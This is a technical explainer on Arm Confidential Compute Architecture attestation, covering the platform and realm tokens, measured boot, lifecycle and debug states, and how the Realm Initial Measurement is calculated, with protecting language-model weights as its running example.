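# Arm CCA attestation: realm tokens, platform tokens and the keys behind them

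## Realms, the firmware beneath them and the parties to an attestation

The Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a set of hardware and firmware specifications for running virtual machines whose contents the server's operator cannot read. Arm, which licenses processor architectures to chip makers, calls such a virtual machine a Realm. CCA is one of several confidential-computing technologies, which protect data while a processor works on it. Disk and network encryption do not protect data once a program decrypts it for use. A Realm can obtain a signed report on its own contents and on the machine beneath it. Producing such a report and having a distant party check it is called remote attestation.

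Suppose a company rents servers from a cloud provider to run a language model it has trained. It stores the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, in encrypted form, and a virtual machine on the provider's server needs the decryption key to load them. On an ordinary server, sending that key also exposes the weights to the provider, because the hypervisor, the software that creates and schedules virtual machines, can read the memory of every machine it runs. The company therefore needs a virtual machine whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. Before sending the key, it also needs to verify remotely that the key will go to such a machine and that the machine contains the right software. Arm (2025) sets out the same two requirements in its introduction to the architecture: isolation from all untrusted agents, and a way to establish that the isolated environment started in a trustworthy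 state.

### Four worlds on one processor

Arm processors run software at four privilege levels, called exception levels: EL0 for applications, EL1 for operating-system kernels, EL2 for hypervisors and EL3 for the most privileged firmware. Software can normally inspect and change whatever runs at lower levels. TrustZone, an older Arm feature, separately divides the system into a Normal world and a Secure world. *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026) explains that cloud customers cannot simply move into the Secure world because it is a single trust domain with a fixed partition, typically controlled by the platform vendor, and cannot accommodate many tenants who distrust one another and the host.

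CCA relies on the Realm Management Extension (RME), a processor feature that adds a Realm world and a Root world. A world is a security state of the processor together with a physical address space, the set of memory pages that belongs to that state. *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, a 2023 article by Li, Li and colleagues at Columbia University and Arm, is the source for the access rules in the table.

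| World | What runs there | Memory it can access |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The hypervisor, the host operating system and ordinary virtual machines | Normal |
| Secure | The platform's own security services | Secure and Normal |
| Realm | Realms, and the firmware that manages them | Realm and Normal |
| Root | The monitor firmware at EL3 | All four |

The hardware enforces these rules page by page. A granule protection table records which address space each granule of memory (4 KB in the design that Li and colleagues describe) belongs to, and the processor checks the table on every memory access. A hypervisor can still point an entry in its own page tables at a Realm's memory, but when it tries to use the entry, the check fails and the processor raises a fault before any data leaves the memory system. The same check applies to network cards and other devices that read memory without going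 through the processor. Only the Root-world firmware can write the table. It can move a granule from one world to another while the system runs, so the operator does not have to set aside a fixed block of memory for Realms.

A Realm can read and write Normal world memory, which it needs to do to share buffers with the host's network and disk drivers. The host, which runs in the Normal world, cannot read or write Realm memory.

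### What the hypervisor may still do to a Realm

In its guide to the CCA software stack, Arm (2025) describes CCA's aim as giving the hypervisor the right to manage Realms but not to access their contents. The hypervisor creates and destroys Realms, decides when their virtual processors run, supplies their memory and emulates most of their devices. It cannot read or alter a Realm's memory or register contents.

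To give a Realm a page of memory, the hypervisor first asks the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware that manages Realms, to delegate the page to the Realm world. The RMM checks its records to confirm that the page isn't already delegated, then calls the Root-world monitor, which confirms that the page currently belongs to the Normal world and updates the protection table. From then on, the hypervisor can tell the RMM what to use the page for but cannot access it. The hypervisor can also take the page back at any time. The RMM fills it with zeros before returning it, and if the Realm later accesses the missing address, the RMM stops the Realm from running further. The hypervisor cannot put a different page at that address without the Realm's permission, because that would break the guarantee that a Realm never sees changes to its private data that it did not make.

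A provider can therefore withhold resources from a Realm or terminate it at any time. Arm does not guarantee availability, and for the model company that means an outage, which is far less serious than losing the weights. The guarantees of confidentiality and integrity also have limits. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has no physical access to the server. Stopping live probing of the memory chips requires additional hardware, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing and similar traces, require separate mitigations.

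Isolation alone does not solve the company's problem, because the untrusted hypervisor also loads the first program into a new Realm. During creation, the hypervisor names a page of Normal memory, and the RMM copies its contents into the Realm. A dishonest provider could load a program that accepts the decryption key and sends it to the provider, and CCA would protect that program just as it would protect the company's own. However, the RMM records what was loaded by computing a cryptographic hash of the data and the address at which the hypervisor placed it. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes, and it is fixed once the Realm becomes active. After that, the hypervisor can add memory only at unused addresses and cannot control its contents. The company can compare the fingerprint with the one it expects, provided it has reason to trust the RMM.

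### The RMM, the monitor and the HES

The RMM runs at EL2 in the Realm world, the level a hypervisor occupies in the Normal world, and isolates Realms from one another with the same page-table techniques that hypervisors use. It takes commands from the host through the Realm Management Interface and serves Realms through the Realm Services Interface. Arm kept it small by leaving resource allocation, scheduling, interrupt management and complex device emulation to the host.

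The monitor runs at EL3 in the Root world. It switches the processor between the other worlds, maintains the granule protection table, and can access all memory. Li and colleagues describe some precautions against bugs in it: its own page table maps only its code, a small stack and the protection table, and it never treats the arguments of incoming calls as addresses to follow.

Arm kept CCA's hardware mechanisms few and simple and put most of the logic in firmware, where engineers can ship fixes and outsiders can audit the code. As Li and colleagues point out, the security of the architecture then depends on that firmware being correct. They verified an early prototype in Coq, a tool for machine-checked proofs. They proved that the C and assembly code matches its specification, and that the specification behaves like an idealised machine which rules out breaches of confidentiality and integrity.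 Someone who relies on the result has to trust only about 200 lines of Coq definitions. They also found several latent bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed. The open-source firmware has kept changing since, so the proof does not automatically apply to a current build. A proof about source code also cannot show which firmware a particular server booted.

The third component, Hardware Enforced Security (HES), handles that last point. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026), the draft specification of CCA's attestation format, describes it as the platform's hardware root of trust. A root of trust is the part of a system that must be trusted because nothing beneath it could detect that it was counterfeit or altered. For CCA, a suitable one is an isolated subsystem that handles the first measurements, the chip's lifecycle state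 (whether it is in normal service, open for debugging or retired), its identity and its attestation services. The Runtime Security Engine fills this role in Arm's reference designs for server chips. *Realm Management Extension (RME)*, a page of Arm's documentation for those designs, requires an HES on any platform with RME. The draft specification is a little less strict, since its account of debugging states allows for a "non-HES system".

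While the server starts, the main bootloader hashes each piece of firmware that the Realm world depends on, along with its configuration, and writes each hash to the HES. The HES stores the hashes where software on the main processor cannot reach them. Later, when the RMM requests a report on the platform, the HES combines the stored hashes and the lifecycle state into a set of claims and signs them with the CCA Platform Attestation Key (CPAK).

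### Why there are two layers

CCA evidence has two layers, platform and Realm, and each covers something the other cannot. The RMM measures Realms and reports on them, but the provider's server loads the RMM at startup, and a doctored RMM could report any fingerprint for a Realm. The HES's report would reveal the substitution, because the main bootloader measures the RMM before it runs and stores the result in the HES. The HES has no record of what tenants have loaded, so its report alone would show the model company that the server runs good firmware, but not which program would receive the key.

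The chain has only two layers because a single set of claims from the HES covers everything between it and the Realms: the monitor, the RMM, other firmware that can affect the platform, and the platform's configuration. The monitor does not issue a separate report on the RMM. Measurements made inside a running Realm do not add a layer either. The guest's software can hash the programs it loads after launch and pass those hashes to the RMM, which includes them in its report on the Realm.

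The complete evidence is the CCA token. It contains one platform token, with claims about the chip and its firmware, and one realm token, with claims about a single Realm. Frost and colleagues call the realm token the Realm state token.

### The parties to a key request

The names for the roles in such an exchange come from RFC 9334, the remote attestation architecture document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols. People often call the RFC RATS, after the working group that wrote it.

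In the key request, the *attester* is the RMM and the HES on the provider's server, which report on one Realm. RFC 9334 classes this arrangement as a layered attester because one attesting part reports on another. The *relying party* is the model company's key server, which has to decide whether to act. The *Verifier* is a service that checks the attester's report and returns a verdict, the Attestation Result. Frost and colleagues do not expect the relying party to understand a list of firmware hashes, since it typically works from the Attestation Result.

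Software in the Realm might request a key from the key server, which replies with a nonce, a previously unused random value from the Verifier. The software passes the nonce to the RMM, which places it in the realm token, signs that token and bundles it with the platform token from the HES. The software sends the bundle to the key server, which forwards it to the Verifier. Because the nonce is new, a bundle recorded from an earlier, genuine exchange will fail the Verifier's check. The Verifier reports its result to the key server, which applies its own policy to decide whether to release the key.

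Checking means comparing what the device reports with what other people have stated about it, and RFC 9334 keeps three kinds of statement apart:

- *Evidence* comes from the attester. An example is a signed claim that the Realm's initial contents have a certain fingerprint.
- An *Endorsement* comes from someone who can vouch for the attester, usually its manufacturer. The chip maker might state that a given public key belongs to a genuine CCA platform. Without such a statement a valid signature proves only that the signer holds some key.
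- A *Reference Value* is the measurement that the Verifier expects to find. The model company can calculate the right fingerprint for its own virtual machine image. For the firmware it needs figures from the suppliers.

IETF's *Arm CCA Endorsements* (2026), a companion draft on delivering this material to Verifiers, uses "endorsements" more loosely, to cover both reference values and cryptographic keys. The stricter usage is helpful for working out who has to supply what, since a chip maker cannot know the correct fingerprint of a customer's image.

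One organisation may fill several of these roles. The model company could run its own Verifier or pay a third party to do it. If it accepted verdicts from a Verifier controlled by the cloud provider, it would again be trusting the party it set out to exclude. The platform token can contain a hint about where to find a verification service, but the hint comes from the machine being verified. Frost and colleagues therefore assume that the relying party already has a list of services it trusts and uses the hint only to pick from that list.

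### Reading a claim

A claim is a single statement in a token. In CCA, it consists of a numeric label and a value. In the platform token, for instance, `2395: 0x3000` means that claim 2395, the security lifecycle, has the hexadecimal value 0x3000. Values from 0x3000 to 0x30ff mean "secured", the state of a platform in normal service with no debugging under way. The first two hexadecimal digits give the state, and the manufacturer can use the last two for any purpose.

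The encoding is CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), which represents much the same structures as the text format JSON, such as numbers, strings, lists and maps from labels to values, in fewer bytes. The lifecycle claim is encoded in six bytes as `19 09 5b 19 30 00`. The byte 19 means that the next two bytes hold a whole number, so 09 5b is the label, 2395, and 30 00 is the value. A 64-byte nonce under label 10 begins `0a 58 40`, where 0a is the label, 58 marks a byte string whose length is in the next byte, and 40 is hexadecimal for 64.

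Three further standards build on CBOR. COSE defines ways to sign and encrypt CBOR data. Its simplest signed structure, COSE_Sign1, carries exactly one signature and is a list of four items, namely a protected header that normally identifies the signing algorithm, an unprotected header, the payload and the signature. The signature covers the protected header and the payload, so a change to either invalidates it. A CBOR Web Token (CWT) is a map of claims carried as the payload of such a structure. The claims' labels come from a public registry so that independent programs interpret them the same way.

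The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) extends the CWT with claims suited to devices, including a unique identifier (label 256) and the name of a profile (label 265). EAT is deliberately permissive, and a profile is a document that narrows it for one technology by specifying which claims must appear and in what form. For example, EAT allows one or more nonces of 8 to 64 bytes each, while the CCA profile requires the realm token to contain a single nonce of exactly 64 bytes. Intel's confidential virtual machines and other technologies have their own profiles, so a Verifier built for one profile may be unable to interpret a valid EAT that follows another.

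### The standing of the specifications

Arm's older attestation format, the Platform Security Architecture (PSA) token, has a more stable specification than the CCA token. It is defined in RFC 9783, an informational RFC published in June 2025. An informational RFC describes a technology for implementers and is not an internet standard, but its text does not change after publication. The CCA platform token takes several claims from the PSA token but is a separate format with its own profile.

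The CCA token has no RFC. Frost, Fossati and Mandyam (2024) posted version 00 of their specification on 4 July 2024 as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless renewed. Version 03 followed on 2 March 2026 and expired on 3 September, and no version 04 appears to have replaced it. The draft is meant to become an informational document, and it states that it is neither a standard nor a product of the IETF. It is also unfinished. The section on backwards compatibility contains little more than a note to write one, and the claims numbered 2401 and 2402 carry reminders to register them, so implementers should treat those numbers as provisional.

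The draft also depends on a second document that has kept changing, the specification of the RMM. Arm's *Realm Management Monitor specification* (2024) was a release candidate for version 1.0 in July of that year. By 5 February 2026, when Mathew (2026) wrote to the developers of the open-source RMM in *RMMv2.0 implementation plan for TF-RMM*, Arm had published the first beta of version 2.0, beta 0. It broke compatibility for the commands that hypervisors use but preserved it for those that Realms use, including the request for a token. Version 03 of the token draft follows a beta of this 2.0 specification. Beta 2 was out by 21 May, when Price (2026), an Arm engineer, contributed *arm64* to a Linux kernel discussion. Price called the specification "a bit of a moving target" but hoped that the major changes were over. In July Price adapted the Linux patches to beta 2 but left out one of its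 changes, expecting Arm to reverse it.

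## The platform token and how it differs from the PSA token

The platform token is the set of claims about one chip and its firmware that the HES signs with the CPAK. Frost and colleagues make nine claims mandatory. The table lists each claim with its value from their worked example, with long values shortened.

| Claim | Label | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 265 | Name and version of the token format | `tag:arm.com,2024:cca_platform#2.0.0` |
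| Nonce | 10 | 32, 48 or 64 bytes from the caller | `0D22E08A...` |
| Implementation ID | 2396 | 32 bytes that identify the platform's design | `7F454C46...` |
| Instance ID | 256 | 33 bytes that identify this platform's CPAK | `01070605...` |
| Platform config | 2401 | Hardware options, in the vendor's own encoding | `CFCFCFCF` |
| Security lifecycle | 2395 | Whether the platform is in service, in debug or retired | `12291` (0x3003) |
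| Software components | 2399 | List of measured firmware and configuration | 13 entries |
| Hash algorithm ID | 2402 | Algorithm used for the measurements | `sha-256` |
| Client ID | 2394 | Security domain that requested the token | `1` |

A Verifier should read the profile first, because it determines what the rest of the token means and more than one version is in circulation. Trusted Firmware-A, the open-source reference firmware for Arm application processors, includes a sample token in its *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* document. That token follows the older profile, `tag:arm.com,2023:cca_platform#1.0.0`, and has no client ID. The draft still gives the older name in its section on media types. Its worked example has the same signature, byte for byte, as the older sample, although the signed claims have changed, so implementers should not rely on it to test signature checking.

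The Implementation ID identifies a design, so every server of one model can report the same value. The manufacturer or a certification scheme chooses the value, and a Verifier uses it to look up the design's security properties. The Instance ID identifies a single server. Its first byte, 01, gives the type of identifier, and the other 32 bytes identify the CPAK. Anyone who sees two tokens with the same Instance ID can tell they came from the same server, which is why Frost and colleagues warn about tracking.

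The client ID has only one valid value, 1, which identifies the Realm Management Security Domain, where the RMM runs. In the reference firmware, the RMM has no direct channel to the HES, so it sends its request through the monitor, which never requests a token for itself. The RMM also supplies the nonce. In the reference design, the nonce is a hash of the RMM's public key rather than the Verifier's random value, and it ties the platform token to the realm token.

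Five further claims are optional: the hint about a verification service, a record of manufacturing and testing, a list of components added at runtime, the board's boot keys, and the identities of peer roots of trust in a system that has several.

### How the firmware measurements get into the token

The software components claim lists the hashes that the boot loaders write to the HES during startup, a process called measured boot. On Arm's reference design, where the Runtime Security Engine (RSE) acts as the HES, the Trusted Firmware-A documentation describes the sequence as follows.

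1. The RSE powers up first and runs code from its private read-only memory. It checks and loads its own firmware, then loads the first images for the main processor and for the system control processor, a small companion core on the same chip.
2. The RSE releases those two processors from reset, and they continue their own startup.
3. Each boot loader on the main processor loads an image and computes its hash. In a sample log, the first-stage loader does this for two configuration files and then for the second-stage loader.
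4. The loader sends the hash to the RSE. With it go the number of a storage slot and the signer ID, which is a hash of the public key belonging to whoever signed the image. The loader can add the name of the hash algorithm and a short description of the component.
5. The RSE combines the hash with the slot's current contents and stores the result.

The last step follows a fixed rule, in which H is the hash function and || means that one string of bytes follows another:

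new value = H(old value || measurement)

The reference firmware sets every slot to zero at reset. The measurement is itself a hash of the component, so after one measurement the slot holds

H(0 || H(component))

The token contains this value, so a plain hash of the firmware file does not match it, even when the firmware is genuine. The Verifier has to either apply the outer hash as well or obtain a Reference Value to which the supplier has already applied it.

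The rule protects the record from code that runs later. By the time a modified RMM starts, the loader has recorded its hash, so the modified RMM can at most add measurements to the slot. To produce a genuine RMM's value, it would have to find an input that hashes to that value, which is infeasible with a secure hash function. Only a reset clears the slots, and a reset restarts the machine from the RSE's read-only code.

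The slots are in internal memory that only the RSE's secure firmware can access. More generally, an HES can run on a dedicated microcontroller that shares no critical resources with the main processor, according to the documentation of Islet, an open-source confidential-computing project.

Each entry in the finished list must contain a measurement and a signer ID, and may also include the component's type, its version and the name of the hash algorithm. The thirteen entries in the worked example cover three pieces of RSE firmware, the boot stages of the main and system control processors, the monitor, the RMM and four configuration files. They take up about three quarters of the 1,522-byte token. The IETF's companion draft on endorsements requires a single reference record to cover all of a platform's measurements, so a supplier cannot publish a value for the RMM without also publishing values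 for the rest of the list.

A Verifier can use the measurement to accept only particular builds, or the signer ID to accept anything signed by a known firmware supplier. The looser signer ID policy saves work at each update, but it also admits old builds with known flaws. The version field might have helped exclude them, but according to the Trusted Firmware-A documentation, its code does not yet fill in that field.

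### Updates without a reboot

Arm's *Live Firmware Activation specification* (2025) defines a way to replace a firmware component while the machine keeps running, so that a cloud provider can fix a flaw without restarting thousands of servers. The host software starts the update by calling an agent in the monitor firmware at EL3. The agent prepares the new image in a "prime" phase, while the old one continues to serve requests, and then switches to the new image in an "activate" phase. For some components, every processor core must pause together during the switch so that none calls into half-replaced firmware.

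The host supplies processor time for the update but cannot choose arbitrary firmware. The platform authenticates the new image against the same root of trust it uses at boot. It rejects any image whose security version is below a minimum stored on the platform, so the host cannot reinstall an old build that the platform has ruled out. It must also record the new image's measurement before any of the image runs.

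In *TF-RMM Live Activation Design Discussion*, Przywara, Badarkhe and Mathew (2025) picked the RMM as an early candidate for live updates because it keeps little state of its own and mostly relays requests. They expected these updates to cover only small revisions, and perhaps only fixes.

A live update extends the component's measurement a second time. Suppose a server boots build A of the RMM and later switches to build B:

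- after boot, the value is M₁ = H(0 || H(A));
- after the update, it is M₂ = H(M₁ || H(B)).

A neighbouring server that booted directly into build B reports H(0 || H(B)). Both machines now run the same RMM, but their tokens differ, and M₂ does not match the Reference Value for any single build. The Verifier also cannot recover A and B from M₂, because a hash cannot be inverted.

Frost and colleagues therefore require the Verifier to rebuild the value from a Firmware Activity Log. The Verifier takes the hashes of A and B from the log, checks that it accepts both builds, and repeats the calculation. If the result equals the signed value in the token, the log is accurate. An untrusted host can safely keep the log, because altering, dropping or reordering an entry changes the result. The host can still cause verification to fail by losing or withholding the log.

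A Verifier should judge every build that has run since the last reset, not just the newest entry in the log. If build A had a flaw that let the host read Realm memory, a Realm that started before the update may already have leaked its secrets.

The specifications do not yet give a Verifier enough to do all this. Arm leaves out of scope both the format of the event log and the protocol for obtaining a trustworthy measurement of it. The token draft has only a "TODO" where its guidance on the log should go. A smaller complication is that, in the reference implementation, the RSE clears a component's type and version when its slot receives a second measurement, so an updated RMM may appear in the token without the label "RMM". The RSE also rejects a second measurement with a different signer ID, so a supplier that changes its signing key could not record the update in the same slot.

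### Platform config and the protection of memory

The platform config claim is meant to show which protections the hardware has, since firmware hashes do not. Its most important item is how the platform treats external memory, the chips outside the processor package that hold most of a Realm's data. The granule protection table does not protect those chips from a person who opens the server and attaches a probe to them.

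Frost and colleagues list four levels for the memory protection engine, the hardware between the processor and the memory chips. The right-hand column gives the simplest physical attack that each level still allows.

| Level | Protection | What an attacker with a probe could still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Read the data directly |
| L1 | Encryption | Change the encrypted data without detection |
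| L2 | Encryption and integrity | Put back an older copy that was valid when the chip wrote it |
| L3 | Protection against replay as well | Observe which addresses the processor uses, and when |

The claim should also report whether the chip supports memory encryption contexts (MEC). The draft calls for every RME system to encrypt each physical address space, such as Realm or Normal memory, separately. MEC also lets the chip encrypt each Realm's memory separately, so identical data in two Realms looks different in the memory chips. The draft does not explain how a system that must encrypt each address space could report L0, "none". The remaining items are two features for assigning devices to Realms.

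Arm does not specify where any of this information goes in the claim, which is a string of bytes whose length and layout the implementer chooses. The example value, `CFCFCFCF`, starts with the byte CF, or 1100 1111 in binary. If a vendor stored the memory protection level in the last two bits of that byte, the value would mean L3, but if the vendor used the third and fourth bits from the left, it would mean L0. Both layouts are invented, but the draft does not rule out either.

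A general rule such as "release the key only to platforms at L2 or above" therefore cannot be applied directly to the token. Someone has to translate it for each Implementation ID, using the vendor's profile document. If the supplier publishes a Reference Value with a bitmask marking the bits that count, the Verifier compares only those bits. Without the value and bitmask, the Verifier can confirm only that the mandatory claim is present.

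### Lifecycle states and debugging

A chip passes through several lifecycle states between the factory and disposal, and its firmware may be the same in more than one of them. Arm's security model for CCA therefore allows for a fully trusted state and less trusted ones. The example lifecycle value 12291 is 0x3003 in hexadecimal, which means that the platform is secured. The 3 in the lower byte is vendor-specific.

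| Range | State | Can the platform return to "secured"? |
|---|---|---|
| 0x0000–0x00ff | Unknown, an invalid value that must not occur | Not applicable |
| 0x1000–0x10ff | Assembly and test | Not yet in service |
| 0x2000–0x20ff | Security provisioning | Not yet in service |
| 0x3000–0x30ff | Secured | Already there |
| 0x4000–0x40ff | Debugging of the Realm Management domain | Yes |
| 0x5000–0x50ff | Recoverable debugging of the Root world | Yes |
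| 0x6000–0x60ff | Decommissioned | No |

Debugging here means opening a normally closed interface for inspecting firmware. Frost and colleagues describe debugging of the Realm Management domain, which includes the RMM, as always recoverable. Root-world debugging, which reaches the monitor, is recoverable on a platform with an HES. On a platform without one, it is usually permanent, and the platform reports itself as decommissioned. Platforms without an HES can exist because Arm's security model only "strongly recommends" one, as quoted in Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support*.

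The draft contradicts itself about the 0x4000 range. Its text and state diagram show a way back to "secured", but a table labels the range "Non-Recoverable CCA Platform Debug". The label closely follows the wording of the PSA specification and was probably copied from there, so the text and diagram are the better guide.

In Arm's design, the RSE, rather than the main processor, controls this state. The RSE is the isolated subsystem that signs the claim, and according to Arm's *RTE Introduction* (2023), it also contains a lifecycle manager that handles the chip's debug-access signals.

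The lifecycle claim is necessary because the token's other claims may not reveal that debugging is enabled. For example, two servers of the same model have booted the same firmware release. The first is in normal service, but an engineer has enabled debugging of the Realm Management domain on the second. The loaders measured the same images on both, so all thirteen software entries match, as do the profile, Implementation ID, platform config, hash algorithm and client ID. The Instance IDs and nonces differ, but they would differ between any two servers. The only difference caused by the debugging is in the lifecycle claim, which is 0x3000 on the first server and 0x4000 on the second.

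The model company should not send its decryption key to the second server. Frost and colleagues note that any debug state exposes memory the platform would otherwise protect, and here the exposed firmware manages every Realm on the machine. A Verifier that compared only firmware hashes would pass both servers. The common description of a platform token as a signed list of firmware measurements omits the claim that reports the debug state, which is the only claim that distinguishes the safe server from the unsafe one.

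The lifecycle claim covers only the server's state when the HES collects the claims. If the engineer closes the debugging session and the server returns to "secured", its next token will look like the first server's and will contain no record of the session.

### The PSA token beside it

Several of these claims come from Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA), a family of hardware and firmware specifications for device makers, with open-source reference code and a certification programme. In RFC 9783, *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues (2025) define the token that a PSA device produces. They note that these devices are typically constrained, with little processing power or network capacity.

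PSA divides a device into a secure environment and a non-secure one. A boot loader measures the software at startup, and an attestation service in the secure environment signs the results with the Initial Attestation Key (IAK). The attestation service is the only signer, and the evidence has a single layer. The specification does not cover measurements taken after startup.

| | PSA token | CCA platform token |
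|---|---|---|
| Intended devices | Typically small, constrained devices | Machines for large, compute-intensive workloads |
| Who requests it | Software in either environment | The RMM only |
| Shared labels in the range 2394–2400 | 2394, 2395, 2396, 2399, 2400 | The same five |
| Claims of its own | Certification reference (2398) and boot seed (268), both optional | Platform config (2401) and hash algorithm (2402), plus optional claims 2403–2406 |
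| Signing key | IAK, which may be a public-private key pair or a shared secret | CPAK, a public-private key pair |
| Signed structure | COSE_Sign1, or COSE_Mac0 for a shared secret | COSE_Sign1 |
| Reported measurement | H(component) | H(0 \|\| H(component)), extended by live updates |
| Second token | None | The realm token |

Both tokens use EAT's general labels for the nonce, Instance ID and profile, and neither uses label 2397. The platform token has no equivalent of the PSA token's certification reference, which links a device to its entry in a certification database, or of its boot seed, which lets a Verifier tell one startup of a device from another.

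The same claim label can have different meanings in the PSA token and the CCA platform token. Claim 2399 lists software components in both, but only CCA applies the outer hash, so a Reference Value calculated for one token will not match the other. Under label 2394, a PSA device reports a negative number for a caller in the non-secure environment and a positive number for one in the secure environment, while a CCA platform always reports 1.

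The lifecycle claim is the most dangerous to mix up because both tokens use the same number ranges. On a PSA device, 0x4000 means a debugger can reach software outside the root of trust. Tschofenig and colleagues allow a Verifier to trust the device's reports in that state, as in "secured". On a CCA platform, 0x4000 means a debugger can reach the domain where the RMM runs. A policy written for PSA devices and reused for CCA would accept the second of the two servers above.

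People often mistake the CCA token for a PSA token with a realm token added, and the documents make this easy to do. Frost and Fossati worked on both specifications. The CCA draft marks several of its labels as PSA claims and includes advice on "implementing a PSA Verifier". Its IANA registration request also lists four of the shared labels under new names that begin with "arm-platform", although RFC 9783 has already registered them under names that begin with "psa".

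PSA devices and CCA platforms also share code. Trusted Firmware-M, the reference implementation for PSA devices, includes the RSE firmware that provides HES services on CCA platforms. Loaders on a CCA server send their measurements through a function named `psa_call` and receive error codes that begin with `PSA_ERROR`. Those names refer to the programming interface, and the server still produces a CCA platform token.

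Software that confuses the two formats may not fail immediately. A CCA platform token contains every label that RFC 9783 makes mandatory, with values of the right type and length. EAT forbids a receiver to reject a token merely because it contains unfamiliar claims, so labels 2401 and 2402 are not grounds for rejection. A PSA Verifier that skipped the profile check could therefore parse the whole token without an error. With the reference design, it would then fail at the nonce check, because the nonce holds a hash of the RMM's key instead of the Verifier's own random value. If a developer relaxed that check to get past the failure, the Verifier would accept old tokens and misread the debug state. The profile string is meant to prevent this, so a Verifier should check it before any other claim and reject any value it does not recognise.

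## The realm token: what is measured at launch and while the Realm runs

The model company can use the platform token to judge whether to trust the RMM. The realm token identifies the software that would receive the decryption key. Frost and colleagues define nine claims for the realm token, and only the profile claim is optional.

| Claim | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 10 | 64 bytes from the software that requests the token |
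| Profile | 265 | `tag:arm.com,2024:realm#2.0.0` |
| Realm Personalization Value (RPV) | 44235 | 64 bytes that the host supplied when it created the Realm |
| Hash algorithm ID | 44236 | Name of the algorithm used for the measurements |
| Realm public key | 44237 | The public half of the RAK, the key that signs this token |
| Realm Initial Measurement (RIM) | 44238 | One hash of 32, 48 or 64 bytes |
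| Realm Extensible Measurements (REMs) | 44239 | A list of exactly four hashes |
| Public key hash algorithm ID | 44240 | Name of the algorithm for hashing the realm public key |
| Memory encryption policy | 44243 | `shared` or `private` |

A Verifier may issue a nonce shorter than 64 bytes. Arm (2024) says the Realm's software should then pad it with zeros, and recommends at least 32 bytes of unique data. The two claims about the public key mainly tie the realm token to the platform token. The host picks the hash algorithm for the measurements when it creates the Realm, so a Verifier needs a Reference Value calculated with the same algorithm.

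The memory encryption policy is the least documented of the nine claims. The draft's formal grammar makes it mandatory, but the draft has no section explaining it and no request to register its label. Version 1.0 of the RMM specification does not include it. Its two values presumably show whether a Realm shares a memory encryption context with other Realms or has its own, a separation that the MEC feature makes possible. TF-RMM's *RTT map/unmap flows*, part of the documentation for the open-source RMM, is consistent with this: it describes the firmware clearing new pages under the Realm's own context identifier. If so, a company that wants a separate context can require the value `private`, but it would still need the vendor's layout of the platform config claim to learn how strong the encryption is.

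### How the RMM calculates the RIM

The RIM is a running hash of the calls that the host makes to construct a Realm. The first call, `RMI_REALM_CREATE`, supplies a structure of parameters. The RMM prepares a blank copy of this structure, filled with zeros, and copies seven fields into it: the feature flags, the width of the Realm's address space, the vector length, the numbers of breakpoints, watchpoints and performance counters, and the hash algorithm. The hash of the result is the starting value:

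M₀ = H(measured parameters)

The other fields stay at zero, so the host can vary them between launches without changing the RIM. They include the RPV, the location of the Realm's page tables and an internal identifier for the virtual machine.

For each later call that affects the measurement, the RMM fills in a record that Arm calls a measurement descriptor. It contains the RIM so far and some details of the call, and its hash becomes the new RIM:

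Mᵢ = H(descriptor containing Mᵢ₋₁ and the details of call i)

Three calls extend the RIM in this way. Every descriptor also includes its own type and length.

| Call | Effect | Details in the descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| `RMI_RTT_INIT_RIPAS` | Declares a range of addresses to be RAM | Start and end of the range |
| `RMI_DATA_CREATE` | Copies one page into the Realm | The page's address in the Realm, flags, and a hash of the page's contents |
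| `RMI_REC_CREATE` | Creates a virtual processor | A hash of its initial registers, program counter and flags |

The step-by-step procedure for the first of these calls omits the current RIM from the descriptor. This looks like an oversight, because the specification's general rule includes the current RIM in every descriptor, and omitting it would erase the record of everything before the call.

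The RMM makes one descriptor for each page-table entry in a RAM range, so the RIM depends on the size of the entries the host uses. If the host describes 2 MB of RAM with one large entry, the RMM extends the RIM once. If it uses 4 KB entries, the RMM extends the RIM 512 times and produces a different value for the same memory. The RMM measures only those virtual processors that can run as soon as the Realm starts. The host can also ask the RMM not to measure a page's contents, in which case the descriptor contains zeros in place of the content hash. The host can then put anything in that page, but it cannot hide that the contents were not measured, because the page's address and the flag that switched off the measurement still go into the RIM.

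### A worked example with two pages

Suppose a Realm has two pages of initial memory, A and B, at addresses a and b. Leaving out the type and length fields, the RMM calculates:

- M₁ = H(M₀, a, flags, H(A))
- M₂ = H(M₁, b, flags, H(B))

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, but simple arithmetic shows the same behaviour. Let the starting value be 5, let the contents of A and B be the numbers 11 and 20, and replace the hash with this rule:

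new value = (10 × old value + 3 × address + contents) mod 97

Here "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97.

| What the host does | After the first page | After the second page |
|---|---|---|
| Loads A at address 1, then B at address 2 | 64 | 84 |
| Loads B at address 2, then A at address 1 | 76 | 95 |
| Loads A at address 1, then B at address 3 | 64 | 87 |

The first two rows leave the Realm with identical memory, but their results differ because each step multiplies the previous value before adding to it. The third row differs from the first only in B's address. Anyone could find other pages that also give 84 under this toy rule, but finding such a match is infeasible with a secure hash function. A dishonest host therefore cannot load different software and adjust the order or addresses until the RIM matches the expected value.

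The RMM stops extending the RIM when the host activates the Realm, but the measured pages can still change afterwards if the guest's software doesn't guard against it. In the sequence Arm describes, the host removes a page of the initial image, which marks its address as destroyed, and then supplies a new page there. The RMM wipes the new page, so the host cannot choose its contents. During normal startup, the guest asks the RMM to treat all its memory as RAM. If that request covers the destroyed address, the guest accepts a blank page in place of measured code or data, and the RIM does not change. The guest can prevent this with an option that makes the request fail at any destroyed address. The guest's code must set this option, so an owner should check that it does before approving an image.

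### Predicting the RIM when the host controls the loading

Because order matters, Arm expects the Realm's owner and the host to agree on it in advance. The owner does not have to trust the host to follow the agreed order. If the host departs from it, the RIM does not match the expected value, so the Verifier rejects the Realm and the key server does not release the key.

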